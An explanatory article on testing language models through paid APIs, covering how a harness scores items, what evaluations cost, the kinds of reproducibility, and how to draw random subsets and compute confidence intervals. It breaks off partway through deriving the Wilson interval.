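# Evaluating language models through paid APIs on small random samples: cost, precision and reproducibility

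## How a language model is tested through a paid API

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. The companies behind the best-known models mostly keep the program private and sell access to it over the internet, charging by the amount of text sent and received. Running a full benchmark can therefore be expensive, so researchers often run only part of one.

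Suppose a researcher has a benchmark of 1,000 items but can afford to test only a tenth of them. She uses a random number generator to pick a random subset of 100 items, with each item equally likely to be chosen. She sends those items to the model, marks the replies, finds 80 correct and reports an accuracy of 80%.

Her readers will want to know how far the 80% may lie from the full score, the accuracy on all 1,000 items. The full score would be 8% if the model failed all 900 items she left out, and 98% if it got them all right. Because she drew the sample at random, both results are extremely unlikely, and statistics can put a much narrower range around the 80%. Readers may also ask whether the same 100 calls would produce 80 correct answers again tomorrow, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and whether the model will still be available. *Create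 a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for calls to its Claude models, lists November 30, 2026 as the end of life of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about fourteen months after the date in the model's full name, September 29, 2025.

### One item, from file to score

The researcher uses a harness, code that sends the 100 questions to the model, collects the answers and scores them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to how Claude models reason before they answer, contains a sample question that could come from an arithmetic benchmark, which is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The benchmark file would list this question with the correct answer, 21.

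The harness first turns the item into a prompt, the text sent to the model. It may send the question alone or add an instruction such as "Put the final number on the last line." The researcher chooses the wording, which is part of the measurement because different wording can change the answer.

The harness then sends a call through the API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program requests something from another, here over the internet. The call goes to an endpoint, meaning an address together with a model name. One model can be available at several addresses. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for a flagship model, lists both a "Responses" and a "Chat Completions" route. A call to a Claude model contains the model name, the messages and a cap on the length of the output. The researcher can add settings and a system prompt, which is a block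 of standing instructions or background for the model. The API is stateless, so the model receives only what the current call contains. If the harness sends each item in its own call, the answer to item 57 cannot depend on what the model wrote for item 56.

When the prompt arrives, the provider's software splits it into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of "encoded", which might be split into "en", "code" and "d". For Claude models, a token covers roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At that rate, the 52-character question about 1071 and 462 is about 15 tokens long. Providers bill by the token, with separate rates for input and output.

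The model then generates its reply, a step that involves chance. Dobriban defines a generative model as a learned probability distribution that can be sampled. Many outputs are possible for a given input, some much more probable than others, and the user receives one of them. A language model usually builds that output token by token. It scores each candidate for the next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. This repeats until the reply is complete or reaches the cap.

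A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, according to the programming site Real Python. A high temperature makes the candidates' probabilities more even, and a low one gives almost all the probability to the candidate with the highest score. Dobriban notes that a temperature of 0 can make a language model deterministic, so that it gives the same reply every time, but researchers can't count on this over a paid API. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at 0, both on its own service and on the cloud platforms that also offer its models.

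Providers are also removing the temperature setting from their strongest models. Claude models released after Opus 4.6 reject any value other than 1.0, Real Python reports, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 introduces GPT-6 Astra as a model without custom temperatures. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher et al., 2025), a catalog of bad habits in code that calls language models, advises programmers always to set the temperature explicitly, and to set it low where they want repeatable results. That advice was workable for the models of the time, but researchers who test these newer models have to accept the randomness the provider has chosen.

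The API returns the text of the reply, the name of the model, the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens. The researcher can work out the bill from the token counts.

Scoring this item is nearly trivial, but the rule must still handle replies in different formats. The guide to thinking shows two sample replies to the question, both correct. One is a single sentence with the answer at the end, and the other opens with a heading and works through Euclid's algorithm, the repeated division that leads to 21. A rule that takes the first number in the reply would pick up 1071 in either case and mark a correct answer wrong, and a rule that accepts only the bare string "21" would reject both. For program code, the rule might be a set of tests that the code must pass, and for essays, another language model may act as the judge.

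Some calls return no answer to score. The model may refuse the request, or the server may be overloaded and return an error. A model that reasons at length can also reach its output cap before it writes an answer, because Anthropic counts the reasoning toward the cap. The researcher has to decide, preferably in advance, whether the harness should repeat such a call, count the item as wrong or drop it. This choice can noticeably change the score on a small subset. Suppose that 4 of her 20 wrong answers were refusals. The model's accuracy is 80% (80 out of 100) if she counts them as errors and 83% (80 out of 96) if she drops them.

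The harness records a one or a zero for each of the 100 items, and the published score is the average of these values.

### What the provider keeps to itself

A researcher would have fewer worries if she could run the model on her own machine, but she would need its weights. These are the numbers set during training, which make up most of a trained model and can run to hundreds of billions. A model is proprietary when the company keeps the weights private and offers only the use of the model. It is open-weight when the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware, typically powerful graphics processors, can run the model, look inside it and keep a copy. Dobriban observes that the most powerful models are proprietary and run on the computers of commercial providers. Companies also sell API access to open-weight models. A researcher who buys this access gives up control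 over how the model runs, but another team can still download the same weights later.

Someone testing a model through a paid API usually has what Dobriban calls black-box access, meaning they can see the inputs and outputs but nothing in between. Gray-box access adds a little more information, such as the probability the model gave to its own output. This information is not always available. OpenAI, for example, does not return these probabilities for GPT-6 Astra.

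The researcher also reaches the model's weights only through the provider's other software. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says this includes the router that handles incoming requests, the classifiers that check for safety problems, and the logic that samples the tokens. Anthropic promises to keep the weights fixed under a given model name, but it makes no such promise about this software, and it acknowledges that updates to it occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. The researcher cannot see the hardware either, and it may affect the results. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2026) list hardware among the factors known to influence how much a model's answers vary, but add that nobody has established how much each factor contributes. The researcher also cannot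 tell from the reply whether the provider has put its own instructions before her system prompt.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on a hard item this text may be much longer than the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that it is ordinary text that the model has learned to produce before its final reply, and in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, anyone can read it. Anthropic, however, never returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. The customer gets either a summary written by a second model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's guide to its own models of this kind, likewise states that the reasoning tokens are not visible through the API. Both companies still charge for them as output. For the item about 1071 and 462, the researcher may therefore pay for a page of division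 and receive one sentence. If the answer is wrong, she often cannot find out whether the model misread the question or made an arithmetic error.

A model's name may not identify a fixed version. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Others denote a snapshot, a version (traditionally with a date in its name) that the provider says it will keep fixed. Mahmoudi and colleagues give the example of an older OpenAI model, for which `gpt-4o` is an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` is a snapshot. They warn that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice. If the researcher reports that she tested `gpt-4o`, a reader cannot tell which version produced the 80%.

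A date in a model's name used to distinguish a snapshot from an alias, but this no longer works for every provider. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation and says it is a common misconception that the shorter names get redirected to newer versions. The word "snapshot" is not a reliable guide either, since OpenAI's changelog uses it for `chat-latest`, a name that the company redirects to a newer model every month or two. A researcher therefore has to look up what the provider promises for the exact name in her code, and she can't inspect the weights to check that the promise is kept.

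### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A second team could check the 80% in several ways, and people use the word "reproducible" for all of them.

The cheapest check doesn't use the model at all. The researcher gives a second team the 100 saved replies and her scoring code, and the team marks the replies again. With an ordinary scoring program, they should get exactly 80, this year or in ten years, and any other result means something is wrong with the files or the code. This check can catch a scoring rule that picked up 1071 instead of 21, but it doesn't show what the model would answer if asked again.

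To learn that, the team has to rerun the evaluation with the same 100 prompts, settings and model. The team can't expect exactly the same result, because the replies vary by chance. A count of 78 or 82 need not mean that anything has changed. The rerun also costs money, and it is possible only while the provider keeps the model available.

The team might instead check whether the researcher's conclusion still holds with a different random 100 items or a different model. The fair check depends on her conclusion. If she claims that this model gets about 80% of this benchmark right, the team should draw a new random subset, because results from another model wouldn't test that claim. The team should test another model if she claims that language models in general do better on arithmetic when the prompt asks for intermediate steps.

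Angermeir and colleagues quote the official definitions of reproducibility and replicability from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. A measurement is reproducible if a different team can obtain it "with stated precision" using the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. In computational work, this means that an independent group can get the same result using the original author's artifacts (code and data). A measurement is replicable if a different team can obtain it with a different measuring system, which in computational work means using artifacts that the team developed entirely by itself.

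Paid evaluations fit these definitions badly. Rescoring meets the ACM's standard of reproducibility, but only for the last step of the work. A rerun is meant to meet it for all of the work, but the measuring system includes a model on someone else's servers, and the second team cannot verify that it is the model the researcher used. Running a fresh subset through her old harness counts as neither reproduction nor replication, because the items are new but the harness is the same. Angermeir and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to repeat published studies of commercial models. They judged that their work matched neither definition, because the models change and the published code and data have gaps, and decided to use the two words interchangeably. Their choice is understandable, since research communities have long defined the terms in different and even contradictory ways.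 For an evaluation through a paid API, it is more useful to name the check: rescoring, a rerun, or a test of the conclusion on new items or another model.

The ACM requires a second team to obtain the same result "with stated precision", which means within a specified margin, not exactly. The researcher reported 80% without a margin. If a second team reruns her 100 items and gets 76%, nobody can tell from her report whether the two results agree.

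## Working out what an evaluation will cost

The researcher tested 100 items because she could not afford all 1,000. She can check whether that is true before she sends a single call. For each model, the bill is:

items × prompt variants × runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + retries

Prompt variants are different wordings of the same item, runs are the number of times the evaluator sends each wording, and the token counts are averages per call. She then adds up the costs for all the models, or multiplies one model's cost by the number of models if they all cost about the same.

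Providers quote prices per million tokens. Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A 500-token prompt then costs a quarter of a cent, and an 8,000-token reply costs 20 cents. An evaluation with 1,000 such items costs $202.50, of which $2.50 is for the prompts. If the replies were only 700 tokens long, the total would be $20.

If she tests five models at that price, with three wordings and three runs of each, she makes 45 passes through the benchmark, and the cost rises from $202.50 to $9,112.50. Using a random tenth of the items would reduce that to about $911. But if she tests only one model that gives short answers, with one wording and one run, sampling would save her $18 and she would lose nine tenths of the data.

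Real prices vary widely. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. Both are older models. If each wrote 8,000 tokens per item, the 1,000 items would cost $607.50 with Opus and $3.25 with Flash. Providers change their prices, so the researcher should check the provider's own page on the day she plans the run and save a copy.

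Because a researcher can't look up how many tokens a model will write, she can run a pilot to estimate it. She sends 20 randomly chosen items, reads the token counts returned with the replies, and scales them up to the full 1,000 items. At 20 cents an item, the pilot costs about $4. Twenty items may miss a rare question on which the model reasons at great length, so she should also work out the worst case. If she caps the output at 32,000 tokens per item, one pass through all 1,000 items can't cost more than about $803.

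### What drives the bill

Hidden reasoning, which is billed as output, is often the largest part of the cost. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested five models on 1,365 multiple-choice questions about magnetic resonance imaging and asked for only the letter of the right option. Four of the models wrote about 5 tokens per question. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 398 because it always reasons before it answers, and the API offers no way to turn this off. Gemini accounted for about half of Radau's spending, even though Radau left it out of the repeat runs and free-text tests that the other four models went through.

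Some of that money went on a failed run, in which Gemini used up its whole output allowance on reasoning for 52 of the 1,365 questions and returned empty replies. Radau discarded the results, limited the reasoning and ran the benchmark again.

The $30.66 that Radau reports for Gemini covers both attempts and some pilot tests. Providers bill for a reply that reaches the cap even if it contains no answer, so a budget should allow for such replies.

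Models that reason more often also have higher prices per token. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on TechCrunch reporting, lists what Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organization, paid to run the same seven benchmarks on different models. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, generated about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767, about 25 times as much. It used about eight times as many tokens, and its higher prices account for most of the remaining factor of three. Reasoning alone does not make a model expensive to test, since the smaller reasoning model o1-mini cost $141, not much more than GPT-4o.

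With agents, the input becomes expensive too. An agent is a model run in a loop. At each step the model outputs a request for an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. Because the API is stateless, every call has to contain the whole record so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and the record grows by 1,000 tokens at each one. The first call sends 1,000 tokens, the last sends 50,000, and all 50 together send 1,275,000. At $5 per million tokens, the input for a single task costs $6.38. If the agent writes 400 tokens per step, its output costs only 50 cents.

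Real agent runs also use far more input tokens than output tokens. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass, according to Hugging Face.

The cost of evaluating an agent also depends on its scaffold, the code that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy. Another, with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, cost $171 and reached 42%. Since both the model and the scaffold differed, we can't tell from this pair how much each contributed to the difference in cost. But the researcher can't budget for an agent benchmark from the model's price list alone, and her pilot has to use the scaffold she plans to test.

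Grading can cost almost nothing or more than the test itself. In part of Radau's study, four models answered the questions in free text, without seeing the options, and Grok, a fifth company's model, judged the answers. The judging cost 98 cents. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a model grades each attempt against a list of criteria, 8,316 across the whole benchmark. According to Hugging Face, grading costs $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge. With o1 it would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, roughly twice the $8,000 cost of the agent's own calls.

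### Discounts

Many providers offer a lower price, commonly half, for batch processing, in which the researcher submits her calls together and accepts that the replies may take up to a day. This works well for a benchmark of independent questions, and it would cut the $202.50 to about $101. It is a poor fit for agents because each call depends on the result of the previous one.

Prompt caching saves more on long agent runs than on short questions. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. Caching would save the researcher almost nothing on her 1,000 short questions, since all their input costs $2.50. For the 50-step agent, however, 1,225,000 of the 1,275,000 input tokens are repeats. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for those, the input would cost about 86 cents instead of $6.38, excluding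 any fee for storing the text. Published costs for agents may therefore be higher than a buyer who uses caching would pay. Hugging Face gives $2,829 as the top price of a run on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and notes that this is before caching.

### What published evaluations have cost

Researchers rarely publish their bills, but the ones they have published cover an enormous range.

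| Evaluation | What the bill covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | One API model on 42 sets of tasks | $85 to $10,926 | Hugging Face |
| Artificial Analysis, 2025 | One model on seven benchmarks | $109 (GPT-4o), $2,767 (o1) | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 2025 | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, 21,730 runs | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, 2025 | One agent on 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
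| MRI-Eval, 2026 | Five models on 1,365 items, with repeats, free-text tests, grading and pilots | About $62 | Radau |

Testing could be expensive well before reasoning models and agents. HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford University, cost $10,926 to run on J1-Jumbo, a large model from the company AI21. That is more than a full PaperBench evaluation costs, but HELM's 42 sets of tasks contain many thousands of short questions, while PaperBench has 20 items at about $475 each.

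The number of items is a poor guide to what an evaluation will cost. Radau collected roughly 24,000 answers from the five models, counting the repeats, the free-text tests and Gemini's discarded run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under standard conditions, made slightly fewer runs (21,730). Radau's answers cost about a quarter of a cent each, while the leaderboard's runs cost $1.84 each.

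Sampling would have made no sense for MRI-Eval, because a random subset of 100 items would have saved Radau less than $60 and thrown away most of the information. GPT-5.4 got only 40 of the 1,365 questions wrong, so 100 random items would contain about three of its errors on average. Radau did run into Google's limit of 1,000 requests a day, and judged a second full run of Gemini impractical for that reason.

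### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI measured the decline on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

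In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold per year. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch AI compared prices per million tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running the benchmark. A new model with a low price per token looks cheap on the first measure even if it writes ten times as many tokens, so the second measure is the relevant one for planning an evaluation.

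If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold per year, the researcher's $9,112 study would cost between about $900 and $1,800 a year later, provided she tested models with the same ability as this year's. She will probably want to test newer models, which may cost more. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has been possible only with costlier models.

In the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) explains how both trends can hold at once. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when more money is spent on running them, so a new ability first appears at a high price. Other models then reach the same level for much less, and many more people can use it. Evaluators who want to know about the ability before it spreads have to pay the early price. Cottier guesses that thorough and timely testing would cost "perhaps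 on the order of millions of dollars per year", but gives no breakdown.

Waiting for prices to fall helps evaluators less than it helps users. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI argues that the burden of paying for every use of a model might not last, because the cost of reaching a given ability falls so quickly. This is a reasonable point about users, who can switch to a cheaper model when one arrives, but by then the ability that evaluators wanted to warn about is in wide use. Waiting also doesn't help a second team that wants to rerun a published evaluation, because the team needs the original model, and the falling price comes largely from new models that match an old one's score.

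The tasks are also getting longer. The Decoder describes a 2026 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in which six models each worked on speeding up the training of a small language model. METR let them spend up to $10,000 on this task, which would be a single item in a benchmark.

### What researchers cut to save money

When an evaluation would cost too much, many researchers cut the number of items, often only for the models they pay for by the call. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that shows a model the same image and question twice. They ran nine open models on the standard versions of 12 benchmarks, but used at most 1,000 items per benchmark for three proprietary models "due to inference cost". Even with this cap, the main comparison could take up to 72,000 paid calls (3 models × 12 benchmarks × 1,000 items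 × 2 prompts), and the new prompt roughly doubles the input. The paid models all came from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google.

The cap does little harm to the paper's main claim, because Zhang and colleagues compare the two prompts on identical items within each model. The proprietary models were tested on fewer items, though, which matters to a reader comparing GPT-5.4 mini with an open model. On any benchmark with more than 1,000 items, their scores come from different sets of questions.

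Agent researchers make much larger cuts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 software problems instead of the full benchmark's 500. Running one agent on those 50 has cost as much as $1,600, so the full set would cost $16,000 at the same price per problem. The leaderboard's $40,000 covered only one run of each combination of model and benchmark, and eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. OpenAI offers PaperBench Code-Dev for groups that can't afford the full PaperBench. It keeps all 20 papers but doesn't execute the agent's code, which reduces the cost to about $4,200. This also changes what the benchmark measures, because code that looks right may still fail to reproduce a paper's results.

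### Who can still afford to check

Hugging Face argues that money now limits academic groups, journalists and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) before technical skill does. It gives the example of comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each, which would cost more than $150,000. A single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

The claim is probably too broad for the institutes. According to the same article, the UK's institute recently ran agents for millions of steps. Some nonprofits can pay too: METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The claim is better supported for universities and journalists, although the evidence consists of prices, not a count of studies that people abandoned. They can still afford some evaluations. MRI-Eval, which has a single author in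 a university radiology department, cost less than many textbooks.

They lose the ability to check the most expensive results, which are often the ones developers advertise. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warns that fewer labs will be able to confirm or challenge a developer's own figures. DeepLearning.AI has an interest here, as its founder Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis, but the arithmetic supports the warning. A developer can run its agent on PaperBench several times and publish the best configuration. An outside group with $1,000 can pay for about two of the 20 papers, and if the agent does badly on both, the developer can reply that those two were unusually hard.

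## Drawing a random subset and putting an interval on the score

If an outside group tests a model on two of PaperBench's 20 papers, the developer may object that those two were unusually hard, either because the group picked hard ones or because it had bad luck. If the group drew the papers at random, nobody can fairly accuse it of picking hard ones. It could still have drawn a hard pair by chance, since some of the 190 possible pairs are harder than others. But because the draw was random, the group can calculate how far chance is likely to have moved the score.

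### The draw

The researcher starts with a list of all 1,000 items, each with a fixed identifier, from one stated version of the benchmark. If she wants to exclude any, such as items with a wrong answer key, she does so before seeing any replies. She then chooses a seed, a number that determines the random number generator's output, and uses the generator to shuffle the list. The first 100 items are her subset. This is drawing without replacement, so no item can appear twice, and each has a 10% chance of selection. If she later finds more money, she can add the next 100 items, and the 200 together will still be a random subset. Her decision to add them must not depend on the score, because adding items only when the result is disappointing produces scores that are too high on average.

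She saves the 100 identifiers as well as the seed, because the seed recreates the subset only for a team that has the list in the same order and a random number generator that works the same way. She also sends the same 100 items to every model she tests, so that no model gets an easier set.

The 20 pilot items from her cost estimate can count toward the 100 if she drew them at random and changed nothing afterwards. If she used them to improve her prompt, they can't count, because the prompt is fitted to them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes of its kind. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A researcher who only needs to check that her harness works can set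 aside far fewer than 70–80%.

Taking the first 100 items of the benchmark file doesn't give a random sample. Files are often ordered by subject, source or difficulty. GSM-Symbolic, for example, fills templates of grade-school math problems with different names and numbers, and includes 50 versions of each template. If a file listed the versions together, its first 100 items would cover only two templates. Even in a file with no visible order, items 101 to 1,000 have no chance of selection, so the formulas below don't apply. Other researchers who take the first 100 will also get the same unrepresentative items, so their agreement will look like confirmation. Zhang and colleagues describe their cap on paid models as "up to 1,000 samples", a phrase that specifies the size of the subset but not how they drew it.

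### The standard error

Suppose the model would get a share p of all the items right. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is its average squared distance from p. The distance is 1 − p with probability p, and p with probability 1 − p, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). The accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

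SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The researcher doesn't know p, so she uses her observed 80%. Her standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. Her margin is therefore 1.96 × 4 ≈ 7.8 points, and her 95% confidence interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. If many researchers each drew their own subset and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

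Halving the margin takes four times as many items, because n is under a square root. In the long-reply example, 100 items cost about $20 and give a margin of ±7.8 points, and 400 items cost about $81 and give ±3.9. The margin also depends on the model's accuracy. With 100 items, it is widest, at ±9.8 points, when the model gets half of them right, and it is about ±3.3 when the model gets 97% right.

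### This benchmark, or questions of this kind?

The 80% could estimate the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark or its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

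If the researcher wants the benchmark accuracy, each question she tests leaves fewer of the 1,000 to estimate, so she can multiply the standard error by the finite population correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of questions in the benchmark. With 500 of the 1,000 questions, the correction is 0.71 and the margin shrinks from ±3.5 to ±2.5 points. If she wants the generalized accuracy, the correction doesn't apply, because the 1,000 questions are themselves a sample. The table gives both margins for an accuracy of 80%.

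| Items drawn from 1,000 | Cost | Margin, generalized accuracy | Margin, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10 | ±11.1 points | ±10.8 points |
| 100 | $20 | ±7.8 | ±7.4 |
| 250 | $51 | ±5.0 | ±4.3 |
| 500 | $101 | ±3.5 | ±2.5 |
| 1,000 | $203 | ±2.5 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means only that no sampling error remains. The model might still answer some items differently in another run.

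For small subsets the correction hardly matters, and the margin depends mainly on the number of items sampled, not the percentage. A hundred items from a benchmark of 100,000 give a margin of ±7.8 points for that benchmark, only slightly wider than the ±7.4 points for a hundred items from a benchmark of 1,000. The choice of target matters much more when the researcher wants high precision. For a margin of ±2 points, the simple formula gives 1,537 items, more than the 1,000 in her benchmark, but with the correction she needs only about 606. She could therefore measure the benchmark accuracy to within 2 points for about $123, but the benchmark has too few items to measure the generalized accuracy that precisely.

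Many published standard errors are for the broader target. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an influential guide by a researcher at Anthropic, assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. This assumption lets Miller study the underlying skill, which is usually what readers care about. But benchmark developers write their questions or collect them from exams and websites, so how well those questions represent "such questions in general" is a matter of judgment. An interval for the benchmark accuracy doesn't need this assumption, because the researcher did the random draw herself.

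Choosing between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also found that the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy when the whole benchmark has been run. For generalized accuracy, it recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. This often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data, which are easier to check with 22 models than with the one or two that a small paid study can afford.

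### Drawing by subject

A simple random draw can contain too many or too few items of one type. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 items are arithmetic and 100 are geometry, and the model gets 84% of the arithmetic and 44% of the geometry right, for 80% overall. A random subset of 100 should contain about 10 geometry items, but it may well contain 6 or 14, and the score will shift accordingly.

The researcher can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing the benchmark into groups, called strata, and drawing at random within each. Here she draws 90 arithmetic items and 10 geometry items. The plain average is still the right estimate, and the margin falls from ±7.8 to ±7.5 points. The gain is small even though the model is far worse at geometry, because most of the variation is between items of the same subject.

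With 10 geometry items she can say almost nothing about geometry, where her margin would be about ±31 points. If she draws 50 items from each subject instead, that margin falls to about ±14, but the plain average no longer estimates the overall score. It would come out near 64%, halfway between 84% and 44%. She has to weight each subject by its share of the benchmark: 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 44% = 80%. The standard error then comes from the strata too:

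SE = √(0.9² × 0.84 × 0.16/50 + 0.1² × 0.44 × 0.56/50) = 0.047.

The overall score then has a margin of ±9.2 points, wider than a simple random draw would give. Drawing equal numbers per subject makes sense only if she wants to report the subjects separately.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this mistake on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects of very different sizes. He used public results from 129 systems to simulate evaluations of 40 tasks. When he gave every eligible project the same chance of selection and took the plain average, the score came out 3 to 4 points too low. Grouping the drawn tasks by difficulty and weighting each group by its share of the benchmark removed most of the bias. It also lowered the standard error to about 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn purely at random, which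 is the precision of about 67 random tasks. Difficulty is evidently a much better basis for strata than the split between arithmetic and geometry in the example above, but a researcher can use it only if someone has already recorded which items are hard.

### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions tell us less than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for these benchmarks:

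SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j from the same group. If the model tends to get items in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If items in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which consists of 250 math problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

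Shared passages matter less when a researcher draws 100 individual questions at random from DROP. If every passage had the same number of questions, only about eight pairs of questions in her sample would share a passage. If she wants only the benchmark accuracy, the simple formula remains valid, because she drew each question without regard to its passage.

The ordinary 95% interval can be too narrow when an evaluator draws whole groups of related problems, for example because each software project takes work to set up. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic with a small open model. He kept the number of problems at 100 and the mix of difficulty levels constant, and varied only the number of templates the problems came from. The standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 versions of each. The interval stayed about 13.5 points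 wide in both cases, so it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with 10.

Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items drawn per group and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74. Drawing ten versions per template gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical ρ was only 0.03, since two tasks from the same project can be quite different. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two projects still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

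Someone with few groups can't correct the interval from her own data. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups many times to see how much the score moves. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project, which leaves nothing to resample. Qiu got much better results by taking ρ from elsewhere, such as other questions or the published results of earlier systems, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For plain accuracy, this brought the coverage of the concentrated designs back to between 93% and 98%.

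### When the simple interval fails

If a model answers all 50 random items correctly, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/50) = 0 and an interval from 100% to 100%. That interval excludes an accuracy of 98%, even though a model with that accuracy would get all 50 items right more than a third of the time. The bootstrap over single items fails in the same way, because every resample contains only correct answers.

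The formula breaks down because it uses the observed accuracy to judge how much the accuracy varies. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this. It consists of every true accuracy p for which the observed result would not be surprising, where "surprising" means more than 1.96 standard errors away and the standard error comes from p itself. For 80 correct out of 100, the ends of the interval satisfy

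(0.8 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/100.

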